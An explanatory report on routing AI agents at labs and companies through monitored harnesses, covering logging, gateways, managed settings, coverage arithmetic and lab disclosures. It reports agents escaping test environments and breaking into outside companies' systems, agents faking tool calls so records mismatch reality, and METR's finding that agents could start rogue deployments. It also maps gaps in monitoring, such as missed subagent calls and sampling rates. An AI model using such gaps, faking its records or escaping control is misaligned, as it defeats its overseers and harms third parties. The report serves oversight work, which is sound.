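# Getting Staff at AI Labs and Other Companies to Use Monitored AI Agents

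## What a monitored agent harness is and why staff uptake matters

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools, such as running commands or editing files. Staff at AI labs and many other companies now give agents much of their work, especially software work. An agent usually has the same access as the person who started it, so if something goes wrong, it can delete data, leak a password or introduce a security hole into a product. Some companies record and review agent sessions. A session is one run of an agent on a task, from the first instruction to the last action. Companies can review only sessions on systems they can see, and employees can often set up a different agent elsewhere without asking anyone. Employees' choices therefore limit what the review can catch.

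AI labs fear that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, could use its access to sabotage efforts to understand the risks of AI, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary from the AI governance research group GovAI. Labs give models considerable access. The essay *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* notes that they use unreleased models to write security-critical code and to analyse the results of safety tests.

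### One coding task, start to finish

Anthropic's guide to its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on its Claude models, gives the example of a programmer who types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a file of code. The model can only take in and put out text, so it cannot open files or run tests itself. It outputs a request to run the project's tests, and a separate program runs them and sends back the result, which shows three failures. The model then outputs a request for the contents of auth.ts and the test file. After receiving both files, it outputs requests to edit auth.ts and run the tests again, and all three tests pass. This loop of requests and results ends when the model outputs a sentence reporting the fix, with no further request.

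The separate program is the harness, the software around a model that makes it an agent by giving it tools, instructions, memory and permissions. Anthropic writes in its glossary, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." OpenAI's Codex works the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a cycle in which every model response is either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it is a request, the harness carries out the call and queries the model again with the output attached.

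"Harness" has older meanings in software testing, where a harness runs code or a model against a set of tests and collects the results. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) distinguishes agent harnesses from these by four conditions that must all hold while the task is running. An agent harness must have a loop of reasoning, action and observation, give the model tools to perceive and change its surroundings, actively manage the text the model sees, and include at least one control that does not depend on the model obeying it.

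A company can oversee an AI agent through its harness because the harness carries out the agent's actions. According to the lecture slides in UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, nothing changes on the disk until the harness runs the tool. In one of their examples, a single typed instruction sets off six commands. The user sees one exchange, but the harness handles all six commands and can record or refuse each of them.

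### What a record of the session contains

Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's own machine, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. A company can also have the program export events to a server of its choosing. Anthropic's monitoring guide lists what that export contains, and until an administrator turns on the content settings it is rather thin. For the task above, the two records compare roughly like this:

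| Step | Full transcript | Export with content settings off |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Its text | Its length, the user and the time |
| First test run | The command and its output | The name of the command-line tool, duration, success or failure, size of the output |
| Reading two files | File names and contents | The name of the reading tool, with the same details |
| Edit and second test run | The changed lines, the command and its output | The names of the two tools, with the same details |
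| Closing message | Its text | Its length |

The export also contains the cost of each request to the model and whether an approval came from a setting or from the user. Someone reading it could tell that an agent had edited a file and run two commands, but not which file or which commands, so they would have little chance of noticing if, for example, the agent had switched off a login check to make the tests pass. Further settings add the commands, prompts and output. Even then, Anthropic supplies only the events, and the company's own software has to find anything odd in them. From here on, "monitored harness" means one whose sessions the company records and reviews, using software, people or both.

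Monitors catch more bad behaviour when the record includes the agent's reasoning. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that monitors caught 80% of bad behaviour on average when they could read the reasoning and 52% when they could not. In Bolin's sample Codex session, the reasoning appears as a readable summary beside an encrypted block.

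Records can also be false. In 2026 internal OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents had learned to fake their tool calls, so the commands in the transcript did not match what had happened. Charnock and colleagues report that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found such techniques in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed.

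### Checks before an action, review after it

In what GovAI calls offline monitoring, a second AI model reads transcripts of actions the agent has already taken and flags suspicious ones for people to review. If the agent has sent a password to an outside server, the reviewers can't undo the leak, but they can have the password changed and find out whether the same thing happened in other sessions.

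A check that runs before the action can stop the password from being sent out. When a check in Claude Code rejects a tool call, the call does not run, and the model receives a refusal message and typically tries another way. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, lists the layers of checks. Claude Code applies hooks (small programs that inspect a call before it runs), then uses a model to classify risk, then asks the user. Codex applies written rules, hooks, a reviewing model that blocks the action if the review itself fails, and limits enforced by the operating system.

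The essay on unmonitored internal use treats logging and later analysis as the minimum AI labs should do. It describes systems that can intervene in real time as a stronger version that labs will probably need soon.

Many of the checks come with the product. Recent versions of Claude Code start in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. An employee who runs it without the company's knowledge still has these checks, at least until they turn them off. But the agent runs without any rules the company would have added, and nobody at the company reviews the record of what the agent did.

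### Agents outside the monitored harness

An ad hoc agent is one that an employee or team sets up outside the monitored harness, whether or not a rule forbids it. In the simplest case, an employee signs in to a vendor's web service with a personal account and gives the agent some work files. The session runs on the vendor's machines, and its record stays in the employee's account, where the company can't see it. However, the agent can reach only what the employee gives it or connects it to.

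A tool installed on a laptop can do much more. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can run any command its user could run, so if an engineer can change the live product from a terminal, the agent can too. Claude Code stores the transcript on the laptop and sends the employer nothing until someone configures export. The same program is therefore a monitored harness if someone adds a few lines of configuration and somebody reads the results, and an ad hoc agent otherwise.

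The third case is a script that calls a model directly. Anthropic's Agent SDK lets a developer start the Claude Code loop from a short program and leave it running unattended. The developer decides which tools run without approval and can bypass the permission prompts, an option Anthropic reserves for isolated environments. Copies of the transcript reach a company server only if the developer supplies the storage. If the script signs in with only an access key, even a configured export lacks an account name unless the company adds one. Scripts are probably the hardest case for an AI lab, since much of its researchers' work involves calling models from code. In its 2026 test of Anthropic's internal monitoring, METR found that the monitoring did not cover agent traffic from outside Claude Code.

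Employees have good reason to care which harness they get. The UT Austin slides cite an experiment in which LangChain, a maker of agent software, changed only the harness around a model. The score on a set of 89 command-line tasks rose from 52.8 to 66.5 out of 100. If the monitored harness is the weaker one, staff who avoid it get a better tool without giving up anything they value.

### How much of the harm a review can catch

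Coverage is the share of agent sessions that run where the company can review them. It is the natural figure to report, but it does not determine how much harm the review catches. That depends on where the harmful sessions are:

share of harmful sessions caught = q × d

Here q is the share of harmful sessions that run on the monitored harness, and d, the detection rate, is the share of reviewed harmful sessions that the review catches. The formula assumes that session review catches nothing outside the harness. A network alarm or colleagues who read the finished code may still catch some of the harmful sessions that session review misses, so the product measures only what session review contributes.

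Suppose a company has 1,000 agent sessions, of which 100 are harmful (an unrealistically high number, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple). The monitored harness covers 700 sessions, and d is 0.9. If the harmful sessions are spread evenly, 70 of them run on the harness and the review catches 63, or 63% of all harmful sessions. If 60 of the harmful sessions are instead among the 300 uncovered ones, only 40 run on the harness. Coverage is still 70%, but q drops from 0.7 to 0.4 and the review catches 36% of harmful sessions.

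The company would catch more harmful sessions by moving more of them onto the harness than by building a better monitor. Raising the monitor's detection rate, d, from 0.9 to 0.99 would be hard and would remove nine tenths of its misses, but it would lift the catch only from 36% to 39.6%. A perfect monitor would reach 40%. Keeping the old monitor and raising q, the share of harmful sessions on the harness, from 0.4 to 0.7 would lift the catch to 63%. Because the catch is q times d, a company with a poor monitor and nearly all its harmful sessions on the harness should improve the monitor instead.

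The catch also depends on which sessions move onto the harness, which the coverage figure doesn't show. Suppose the company persuades staff to move half of the 300 uncovered sessions, raising coverage to 85%. If those 150 sessions include 30 of the 60 harmful ones, q becomes 0.7 and the catch is 63%. If those who agree to move mostly do harmless work, and bring only 6 harmful sessions with them, q becomes 0.46 and the catch is 41.4%.

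Companies can estimate d. Anthropic and OpenAI do this by constructing transcripts that contain harmful actions, called synthetic attacks, and counting how many their monitors flag. GovAI cautions that later filters can discard a flagged transcript before any person sees it, and that the estimate means little unless the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. There is no such test for q, because its denominator includes harmful sessions that nobody reviewed and that the company may not know about.

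### Why harmful sessions may gather where nobody is looking

The gap between q and coverage depends on how risky the uncovered sessions are compared with the covered ones. Write c for coverage and r for the ratio of the two risks, that is, how many times as likely an uncovered session is to be harmful. Then

q = c / (c + r(1 − c))

When r = 1, q equals c. In the bad case above, where coverage was 70% and q was 0.4, r is 3.5.

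An r of that size is plausible, though nobody appears to have measured one. Employees may turn to an ad hoc agent specifically for jobs that the monitored harness blocks or slows down, which are likely to be the ones with unusual permissions. An ad hoc agent also lacks the company's checks, so a mistaken command that the harness would have blocked goes through. And people who intend harm have a reason to choose an agent that doesn't record them.

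Exemptions can have the same effect without any employee making a choice. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, yet its monitors did not catch the Hugging Face break-in. According to Charnock and colleagues, this was because the monitors that read the models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations involved. At 99.9% coverage, r would have to be 999 before half of all harmful sessions fell in the gap. Such a high value seems absurd if the gap is a random sample of office work, but less so if it consists of sessions in which a capable model is practising break-ins.

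The ratio can also fall below one. If uncovered sessions were a quarter as likely to be harmful as covered ones, coverage of 70% would give a q of about 0.9. This could happen where agents doing uncovered work have little access to anything sensitive, such as a customer database they could delete. Limited access also reduces how much harm a session can do, which a count of harmful sessions doesn't measure. A botched slide deck and a stolen copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) each count as one. Charnock and colleagues therefore want outside assessors to check coverage of consequential activity in particular, including sessions that touch production systems, sensitive data, model weights or the machines used for training.

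A company that keeps the credentials for such systems on the monitored harness can tolerate a fair amount of ad hoc use elsewhere. It does have to arrange this, because a tool on an engineer's laptop starts with all of the engineer's access, unlike a personal account, which starts with no access to company systems.

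## How a company routes agents through systems it can monitor

An agent's request to a model starts on a laptop or cloud workspace, under someone's account, in a program with particular settings. It crosses a network, may pass through a company server called a model gateway, and leaves some trace in stored records. A company can set a limit or keep a record at each of these points. Anthropic and OpenAI document most of these controls in detail for administrators of their agents, Claude Code and Codex. The documentation describes what the controls do when set up correctly, but it gives no figures on how much agent use they bring under review in practice.

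### The machine and the sign-in

Many companies manage staff laptops with software that installs programs and settings on all of them from one place. Anthropic lets administrators bring Claude Code under company policy this way by putting one settings file in a system folder. The terminal program, the code-editor extensions, the Code tab of the desktop app and scripts built on the Agent SDK then all follow it. CodeNote's *How to Get Audit Logs on Claude Team Plan Without Upgrading* reports that the Japanese fashion retailer ZOZO does this on every employee's device and sends the resulting records to a database on Google's cloud. If a company already manages its laptops, adding this mostly takes an administrator's time.

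Security software on a managed laptop also logs programs starting, files changing and attempted network connections. OpenAI (2026), describing how it runs Codex for its own staff, notes that these logs mostly show what happened, so the security team has to work out why.

A settings file installed on an engineer's laptop applies only to sessions that run on that laptop. Sessions on machines that Anthropic hosts don't read the file, so Anthropic advises companies whose engineers use them to deliver settings from Anthropic's own servers as well. Cloud workspaces that the company hosts itself are easier to cover, because administrators can build the file into the image from which each workspace starts. Engineers who administer their own laptops can change the policy on them, which is one reason device-management software can reinstall it on a schedule. None of these measures cover a computer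 that the company doesn't manage.

The account an engineer signs in with determines what the company can read afterwards. OpenAI makes its staff log in to Codex through ChatGPT and ties their access to the company's workspace, so their activity appears in its compliance logs. Codex sessions that use an API key instead (a secret string that gives a program paid access to a model) do not appear in those exports, according to OpenAI's *Governance* page. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* lists the same gap for Claude Code.

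### Settings a company can fix

Managed settings are settings that an administrator fixes and users cannot change. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* calls these "requirements" and distinguishes them from "managed defaults", which look much the same in a configuration file. Managed defaults are starting values that Codex restores at every launch but that users can change during a session.

Suppose a company wants Codex to run in a sandbox, which confines the agent to certain files and network addresses. If the sandbox is a requirement and an engineer's own settings conflict with it, Codex falls back to a permitted value and notifies the engineer. If the sandbox is a managed default, the engineer can turn it off for the current session, and it comes back the next time Codex starts.

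Anthropic puts both kinds of setting in one file. Most values there are locks, but the model named there is only the one a session starts with, and engineers can pick another unless the administrator also restricts the list of models. The two vendors' administrator pages compare roughly as follows:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Settings a company can lock | Permission rules, permitted models, tool servers, sandbox limits, where telemetry goes | Approval policy, sandbox mode, web search mode, command rules, tool servers |
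| Settings that only give a starting value | The model for a session | Anything in the managed defaults file, which in OpenAI's example includes telemetry |
| Records streamed during the session | Usage figures and events, with prompt text and tool details off by default | Prompts, approval decisions, tool results, network decisions |
| Records the company can fetch afterwards | Prompts, responses, tool calls and their results | Prompts, responses, user, time, model, amount of text processed |
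| How long the vendor keeps the fetchable records | Six years, or the window the company sets | Up to 30 days |

Mistral AI more bluntly calls the equivalent feature in its own coding agent "a distribution mechanism, not a security control". It tells administrators to use the feature to set safe defaults and to put anything users must never reach behind a control on a server.

Administrators can also stop enforcing a setting by accident. A company may manage Claude Code settings both on its laptops and from Anthropic's admin console. By default, Claude Code applies the highest-ranked source and ignores most settings in the others without warning. If a company keeps its permission rules in a file on each laptop and later publishes one unrelated setting from the console, it could stop applying those rules without noticing. A status command shows which source is in use, and Anthropic suggests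 running it on one machine before sending a policy to the rest.

OpenAI delivers its cloud-managed requirements on a best-effort basis, which keeps people working during an outage but can leave a session running without those requirements. Claude Code exits after about ten seconds if it is signed in to a gateway it cannot reach, which keeps sessions under policy. A company that cares mainly about coverage would want the second behavior, but it would then need a gateway that rarely goes down.

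Managed settings for Claude Code, however strict, apply only to Claude Code. If an engineer opens a different agent on the same laptop, those settings won't restrict it and Claude Code's telemetry won't record it. This is the main reason to add controls that aren't tied to any one program.

### The model gateway

A model gateway is a company server that requests to AI models pass through, so that the company can identify, record and limit them. In the arrangement Anthropic describes, engineers sign in to the gateway with a work account and receive their own credential, while the gateway holds the company's credential for the model provider. When Claude Code sends a request, the gateway checks who sent it and applies the company's rules on access and budget. It then swaps in the company's credential and forwards the request, so engineers never need to hold a credential for the provider's service.

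Anthropic builds such a gateway into the same program that engineers install. It can limit which models each group of staff can use, cap spending, and deliver managed settings to everyone who signs in. When someone leaves the company, an administrator disables their work account, and by default they lose access to the models within an hour.

For the auth.ts task described earlier, Anthropic's gateway would log four requests to the model and the engineer's identity. Its usage figures would add the model, the amount of text processed and the delay. The gateway doesn't log or store the text that passes through it, including the file contents and test results that the harness sends back to the model. A company that wants the text has to collect it from the harness or run a gateway that keeps it. Even a gateway that kept everything would hold only what went to and from the model, so its record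 of an edit would include the model's request to make it and whatever the harness reported back.

Anthropic charges no licence or seat fee for its gateway, but the company using it pays for a server, a small database and the model use, and someone has to maintain the system. That includes adjusting default limits for a large rollout. By default, the gateway accepts ten sign-in codes from each network address every ten minutes, to stop people guessing codes. In Anthropic's example, 10,000 developers share four addresses and all sign in within an hour, which comes to about 420 sign-ins per address every ten minutes. If nobody raises the limit, nearly all of them will see an error on the first morning, which may put them off using the system.

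The gateway's monitoring has three notable gaps. The gateway doesn't block other routes to a model, so requests sent straight to a provider don't appear in its log. Its sign-in token identifies the person who approved the sign-in, not the program using the token, so a company can't use the log to prove that a request came from the monitored harness. Unattended jobs can't sign in, because sign-in needs a person at a browser, so Anthropic tells companies to connect those jobs directly to the provider.

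Scripts that run on an engineer's own machine are better covered. Once the engineer has signed in, sessions that the Agent SDK starts use the same gateway session and fall under the same policy. At an AI lab, this would include at least some of the researchers who call models from code.

### Network rules

The company's network settings determine whether agents can reach a model without going through the gateway. In Anthropic's example, the firewall blocks traffic to Anthropic's servers unless it comes from the gateway. This rule applies to every program on the network, including agents the company doesn't know about. However, a firewall log typically records that a machine tried to reach a model provider at a certain time, but shows little about what the agent was doing because the traffic is encrypted.

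Blocking model providers at the firewall breaks a small safety feature in Claude Code, which calls Anthropic from the engineer's machine to check that a web address is safe before fetching the page. Anthropic advises switching the check off when it is blocked. Someone also has to keep the list of blocked providers current, and a company whose own product calls a model has to leave that route open for the product.

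A separate set of network rules inside the harness limits where the agent's commands can connect. OpenAI's policy for its own staff lets Codex reach expected destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The harness can log each decision. These rules can stop an agent from sending data somewhere it shouldn't, but only if the agent runs in that harness.

Neither kind of rule covers an employee's home network or phone. An office firewall also cannot control a session that runs on the vendor's machines, where the vendor's network settings apply.

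### Where the records end up

A company can get session records by having the harness stream events to its server while the agent works, or by fetching transcripts from the vendor afterwards. Streaming suits alerts, while transcripts are easier for a reviewer to read from start to finish, and a company can use both. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* presents fetching as the option that needs no infrastructure from the company.

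Anthropic's transcripts contain prompts, responses, tool calls and tool results, with long tool inputs and results cut off at 10,000 bytes unless the company asks for more. Images and PDFs appear only as placeholders. The transcripts leave out anything that happened on the laptop without reaching Anthropic's servers. They also leave out the model's reasoning, which is a real loss given METR's finding on how much it helps monitors.

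A company that adopts the gateway to control its traffic apparently gives up Anthropic's ready-made transcripts and has to assemble its own from streamed events. Anthropic captures the ready-made transcripts while users are signed in with the company's Enterprise account, and a gateway sign-in replaces that login. Anthropic lets administrators lock where the streamed events go, but this doesn't lock whether the events are sent, so administrators also need to lock that setting.

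Vendors keep logs for different lengths of time, and the difference can affect an investigation. Anthropic keeps Claude Code transcripts for six years unless the customer chooses a different period, which can be as short as 30 days. OpenAI keeps its compliance logs for 30 days and tells customers to download them continuously if they want to keep them longer. If a company discovers in March that an agent leaked a password in January, the Codex logs will be gone unless somebody had set up that download.

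Records can also vary within one product. With Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, a company can choose to export the text of sessions that staff start in the desktop app. Sessions started on the web or on a phone export only metadata regardless, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. A dashboard might count both kinds of session as covered, but a reviewer could read only the desktop sessions in the exported data. Codex tasks that run in the cloud have a similar limit. Speakeasy, which sells log integrations, notes in its *OpenAI Compliance Logs* documentation that these tasks send no telemetry from the device, so a customer can observe them through the logs but can't block them in real time.

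Storing the text of agent sessions creates a sensitive archive, so a company also has to decide who may read it. OpenAI advises customers to leave prompts out of Codex telemetry unless their policy explicitly allows storing them, but it turns prompt logging on for its own staff. When a laptop's security software raises an alert about Codex, an AI system reads the matching session log, including the original request and the approvals, and sends its analysis to the security team. OpenAI also uses the logs to track changes in internal adoption, though this misses any session that wasn't logged.

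### One harness for everyone, or several behind a gateway

A company can combine these layers in two ways. It can build its own harness and ask everyone to use it. Or it can let staff choose among several popular harnesses and send all their model requests through a shared gateway, much as Amazon runs outside coding tools through its own cloud service.

With a single harness, a company can make its records as complete as it wants. Every session has the same format, and the record can include approvals, file changes and the checks that ran before each action. An AI lab that uses its own model can also store the full reasoning. Other companies can store only what the vendor returns, which may be a summary or nothing. But one program then has to suit infrastructure engineers, researchers who work in scripts and people who never open a terminal. If the harness matters as much as it did in the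 LangChain experiment, a mediocre company harness could make agents much less useful, and some users will notice.

A company that puts several harnesses behind one gateway can let staff use the tool they like, and it gains coverage it would otherwise have had to persuade them to accept. The gateway can still limit the models and budget within each tool. But the gateway's own record is the only one common to all the sessions, and it may contain only names, times and quantities. For anything more, reviewers have to join exports from the different tools, which contain different fields and are kept for different periods. A gateway also can't verify which program is calling it, so a company that wants to allow only some harnesses has to enforce that on staff laptops.

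The formula from the previous section can be used to compare the two designs. Suppose the company-built harness records the agent's reasoning and the shared gateway doesn't, and take METR's 80% and 52% as the detection rates with and without reasoning. If 60% of harmful sessions run on the company harness, review catches 0.6 × 0.80, or 48% of them. To match that, the gateway design would need 92% of harmful sessions to pass through monitored tools. The gateway design could catch more if the in-house tool is unpopular. If only 40% of harmful sessions run on the harness, review would catch 32%, and the gateway design would need about 62% to match it. METR's averages may not carry over to any particular company.

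Upkeep may decide which approach a smaller company takes. A company that builds its own harness has to keep updating it to match commercial ones, which change constantly. A shared gateway also needs updates, because each release of Claude Code can change what the gateway must forward, and features stop working if the gateway doesn't forward it. Anthropic avoids this problem by releasing its own gateway together with Claude Code. However, that gateway serves only Claude models, and Anthropic doesn't support using Claude Code with other vendors' models through any gateway.

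Companies that use several vendors' models have to decide whether to run a gateway for each vendor or one neutral control point (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic has published its gateway's protocol so that other developers can implement the same features, which should make the neutral option easier if they do. Until then, a company with staff on both Claude Code and Codex probably needs a general-purpose gateway for the traffic, plus each vendor's managed settings to control what the agents do on the laptop.

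### A new engineer's first day

Before an engineer joins a company that uses Claude Code with Anthropic's gateway, an administrator adds her to the identity provider, the system that holds staff accounts. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude apps gateway for Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud* describes this as the only step in onboarding a developer. Device-management software has already installed Claude Code on her laptop, along with a settings file that contains the gateway's address.

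The employee opens the program and starts to log in. The gateway's address is already filled in, so she presses Enter, confirms the gateway's security fingerprint and signs in through her browser with her work account. The menu lists the models her group may use, the company pays for her usage, and her session events go to the company's server. She is using the monitored harness within minutes, without having had to choose it.

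Now suppose that the same company gives her a laptop without an agent and makes her request one. She fills in a form, states a budget and waits for her manager to approve it. An administrator then has to give her access, and she gets an error if she tries to sign in before that. Meanwhile she has a bug to fix, and she may well have a personal account with another agent that works immediately. The company's policy is as strict as before, but it applies to an agent she doesn't have yet.

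The two days differ only in the defaults. A default applies when a person makes no active choice and remains free to choose something else, whereas a mandate is a requirement backed by loss of access or another penalty. In this example the steps divide as follows:

| Step | Default or mandate | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Install the harness before she arrives | Default | She can still install and use another |
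| Fill in the gateway address and pay for her use | Default | The monitored route takes the least effort, and others stay open |
| Preselect a model | Default | She can switch within the permitted list |
| Force sign-in through the gateway | Mandate, within Claude Code | The program stops using any other login or API key left on the laptop |
| Lock telemetry and permission rules | Mandate, within Claude Code | She can't change them, but they don't oblige her to use Claude Code |
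| Block direct traffic to model providers | Mandate, on the company's network | Other agents that need those providers stop working there |

The forced sign-in and the locked telemetry apply to an employee only once she has opened the monitored harness. They don't require her to use it, though an administrator could mistakenly report that they do. She is moved to the harness by the installation, the filled-in address and the budget, or else by the firewall.

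A company can also require the monitored agent without setting it up for staff by default. If it blocks other providers and still makes a new engineer file a request for access, she spends her first day without an agent, and her team has a reason to ask for exceptions. Some exceptions are unavoidable. The automated jobs that test her code overnight can't sign in through a browser, so Anthropic tells administrators not to force sign-in on the machines that run them. If any of those jobs use an agent, the company needs to write down which ones and arrange another way to record what they do.

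## What AI labs disclose about monitoring their own agents

AI labs constantly run unattended jobs like these, many of them using agents. Labs give new models tools and tasks to test them and, in part, to train them, and also have them write code and run experiments. Charnock and colleagues warn that these internal agents may have fewer guardrails than the public product, and that some can reach model weights, safety tests or the means to launch a training run. An unrecorded session can therefore do more damage at a lab than at most companies, and lab staff also have more good reasons to start one.

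A researcher at a lab can call an unreleased model with a few lines of code. To study how the model behaves with tools it has never had, she has to build a harness that provides them. Other experiments need protections switched off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that testers who measure how well a model can break into computers work with reduced safeguards so that they can assess its abilities accurately. A ban on ad hoc agents would stop some of this work, so a lab needs a way to record harnesses it hasn't seen before.

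Labs have an advantage over other companies because they control the servers that answer requests to their own models. Even a home-made harness normally has to send its requests to those servers, so a lab could record them there without persuading anyone to change tools. That record would have the same limits as a gateway's, and it also would not cover staff who use a rival's model or, possibly, researchers who load a copy of the weights onto a research cluster.

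### What five companies have published

Charnock and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that developers do not disclose what fraction of their internal agent activity they monitor. Anthropic has come closest. It described its offline monitoring in April, in the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), and again in an August risk report that covers events up to mid-July. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August report, gives a condensed version of the sampling rates. Anthropic uses two monitors. One reads only the model's outputs, and the other also reads the prompts:

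| Internal traffic | Monitor that reads outputs | Monitor that reads prompts and outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Most common agent harnesses | All outputs with extended thinking, where the model reasons at length first | 25% of exchanges in which a tool call might have a serious effect (coding harnesses only) |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 5% of outputs with extended thinking | 0.2% |
| Traffic of any kind | No general sample | A further 0.02%, applied inconsistently |
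| Traffic the output monitor has flagged | Already read | All |

Both monitors apply to most internal users. Anthropic also leaves some non-coding work out of the monitoring, though it logs most of that traffic.

Overall coverage also depends on how much traffic falls in each row, which these rates leave out. Suppose that every output involves tools and extended thinking. If 90% of outputs come from the common harnesses and the rest from researchers' own, the output monitor reads 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 90.5%, of all outputs. If the split is even, it reads 52.5% at the same sampling rates.

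Sampling also makes it easy to quote a flattering number. If Anthropic samples each output from an uncommon harness independently at 5%, the monitor has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of reading at least one output in a session of 100. Anthropic could then describe nearly all such sessions as monitored. But if the agent does its damage in a single output, the monitor has only a 5% chance of reading it.

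Most flags never reach a person. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's later filters cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases they also removed most of the true alarms. Researchers then review around 50 agent runs a week by hand.

At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage". This probably closes much of the gap that METR found outside Claude Code. The claim is still hard to interpret, because a lab could cover most forms of use and leave out the one with the most traffic.

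OpenAI reports that less than 0.1% of its traffic is unmonitored. Charnock and colleagues use this figure as an example of high coverage within one category of activity that leaves gaps elsewhere, such as in the evaluations behind the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to training runs and evaluations in which a sufficiently capable model uses tools. A lab could also count a session as monitored even if part of its record is missing. METR and Redwood Research estimated that the transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in lacked about 10% of the agents' activity, because the agents' environments had reset or their runs had ended early.

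GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about its offline monitoring, so there is no known coverage figure for Google DeepMind, Meta or Microsoft. Google and Meta gave METR private information about how they monitor agents. Microsoft did not take part in METR's assessment, although its chief executive, Satya Nadella, has signalled general support for letting outside evaluators work inside labs. According to Charnock and colleagues, one of Meta's models reached the internet from a misconfigured test environment and compromised another company's systems, as the press reported in August 2026.

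Outsiders haven't always asked for much detail either. The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, and the index's company survey has sixteen questions on whistleblowing policies and three on internal deployments.

### What outsiders can work out

GovAI concluded that outsiders cannot judge how effective Anthropic's and OpenAI's offline monitoring is from what the two companies have published. For example, OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but this doesn't show how many harmful transcripts both the employees and the monitor miss. Suppose 50 transcripts are harmful and employees flag only the 10 most blatant. If the monitor flags those 10 and 5 of the other 40, it scores 100% on OpenAI's measure while catching 30% of the harmful transcripts.

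GovAI complained that Anthropic reported how often monitors flagged synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks reached a human reviewer. The filter losses in Mowshowitz's account suggest that Anthropic has begun to measure this. But Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's admission that it has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages, and that it sometimes changes filters without checking how many real cases they lose. Even careful readers can get too favourable an impression from what Anthropic publishes. Three days after publishing its April update, Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming, a deliberate attempt to defeat the monitoring, had covered one key component and not the full system.

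GovAI wants companies to report the fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment. It also asks for the fraction of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the fraction of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection.

With these numbers, an outsider could estimate what share of attacks would get a response. Suppose a lab monitors 95% of its coding agents' outputs, 60% of synthetic attacks reach a person, and reviewers escalate 80% of those. About 46% of attacks by coding agents would then get a response (0.95 × 0.6 × 0.8). If the lab monitored only 10% of outputs in its evaluations, with the other rates unchanged, about 5% of attacks there would get a response. A company-wide figure would hide this difference, especially if coding agents produced most of the traffic. The estimate assumes that attacks are no more common in unmonitored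 outputs than in monitored ones, which can be badly wrong, as the coverage formula earlier showed.

A reasonable argument against publishing the full breakdown of coverage by deployment type is that it would help a model or a dishonest employee find gaps in the monitoring. Anthropic concedes that a model with enough awareness of its situation could predict some of these gaps. A lab could address this objection by giving exact figures to independent assessors and publishing rounded ones. Charnock and colleagues include coverage figures among the material such assessors could examine.

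### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the closest look outsiders have had so far at several labs together. METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how staff used AI and how the company monitored it. METR combined this with its own tests of the models and with public documents. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public facts it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

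METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any person's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but did not have the means to make it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

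As part of its evidence on opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. Some of this evidence came from a separate exercise in which one METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring. Besides the gap outside Claude Code, METR found that Anthropic's monitoring missed calls by subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts for part of a task. Charnock and colleagues say Anthropic fixed that bug in less than a day. An outsider probably couldn't have found it by reading Anthropic's publications.

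METR says that any company could leave the process without METR disclosing it, until the company approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether Microsoft is absent because METR never asked it, or because it declined or dropped out. The four companies that remained could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective decision.

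METR also wanted to keep good working relationships with the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. But the companies could not veto the public report, and METR stands by its conclusions, which seem credible as a judgement about the industry in early 2026. The report is much less useful for finding out which lab leaves the most agent use unrecorded.

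The findings also go out of date quickly. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Since then, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as an employee. Anthropic's chief executive has committed to making this access continuous, which should help evaluators keep up as monitoring systems change from month to month. Charnock and colleagues want such evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and don't want the company to have the right to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

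### What the law requires

All of these disclosures are voluntary. However, California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of those models. The provision, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires these summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

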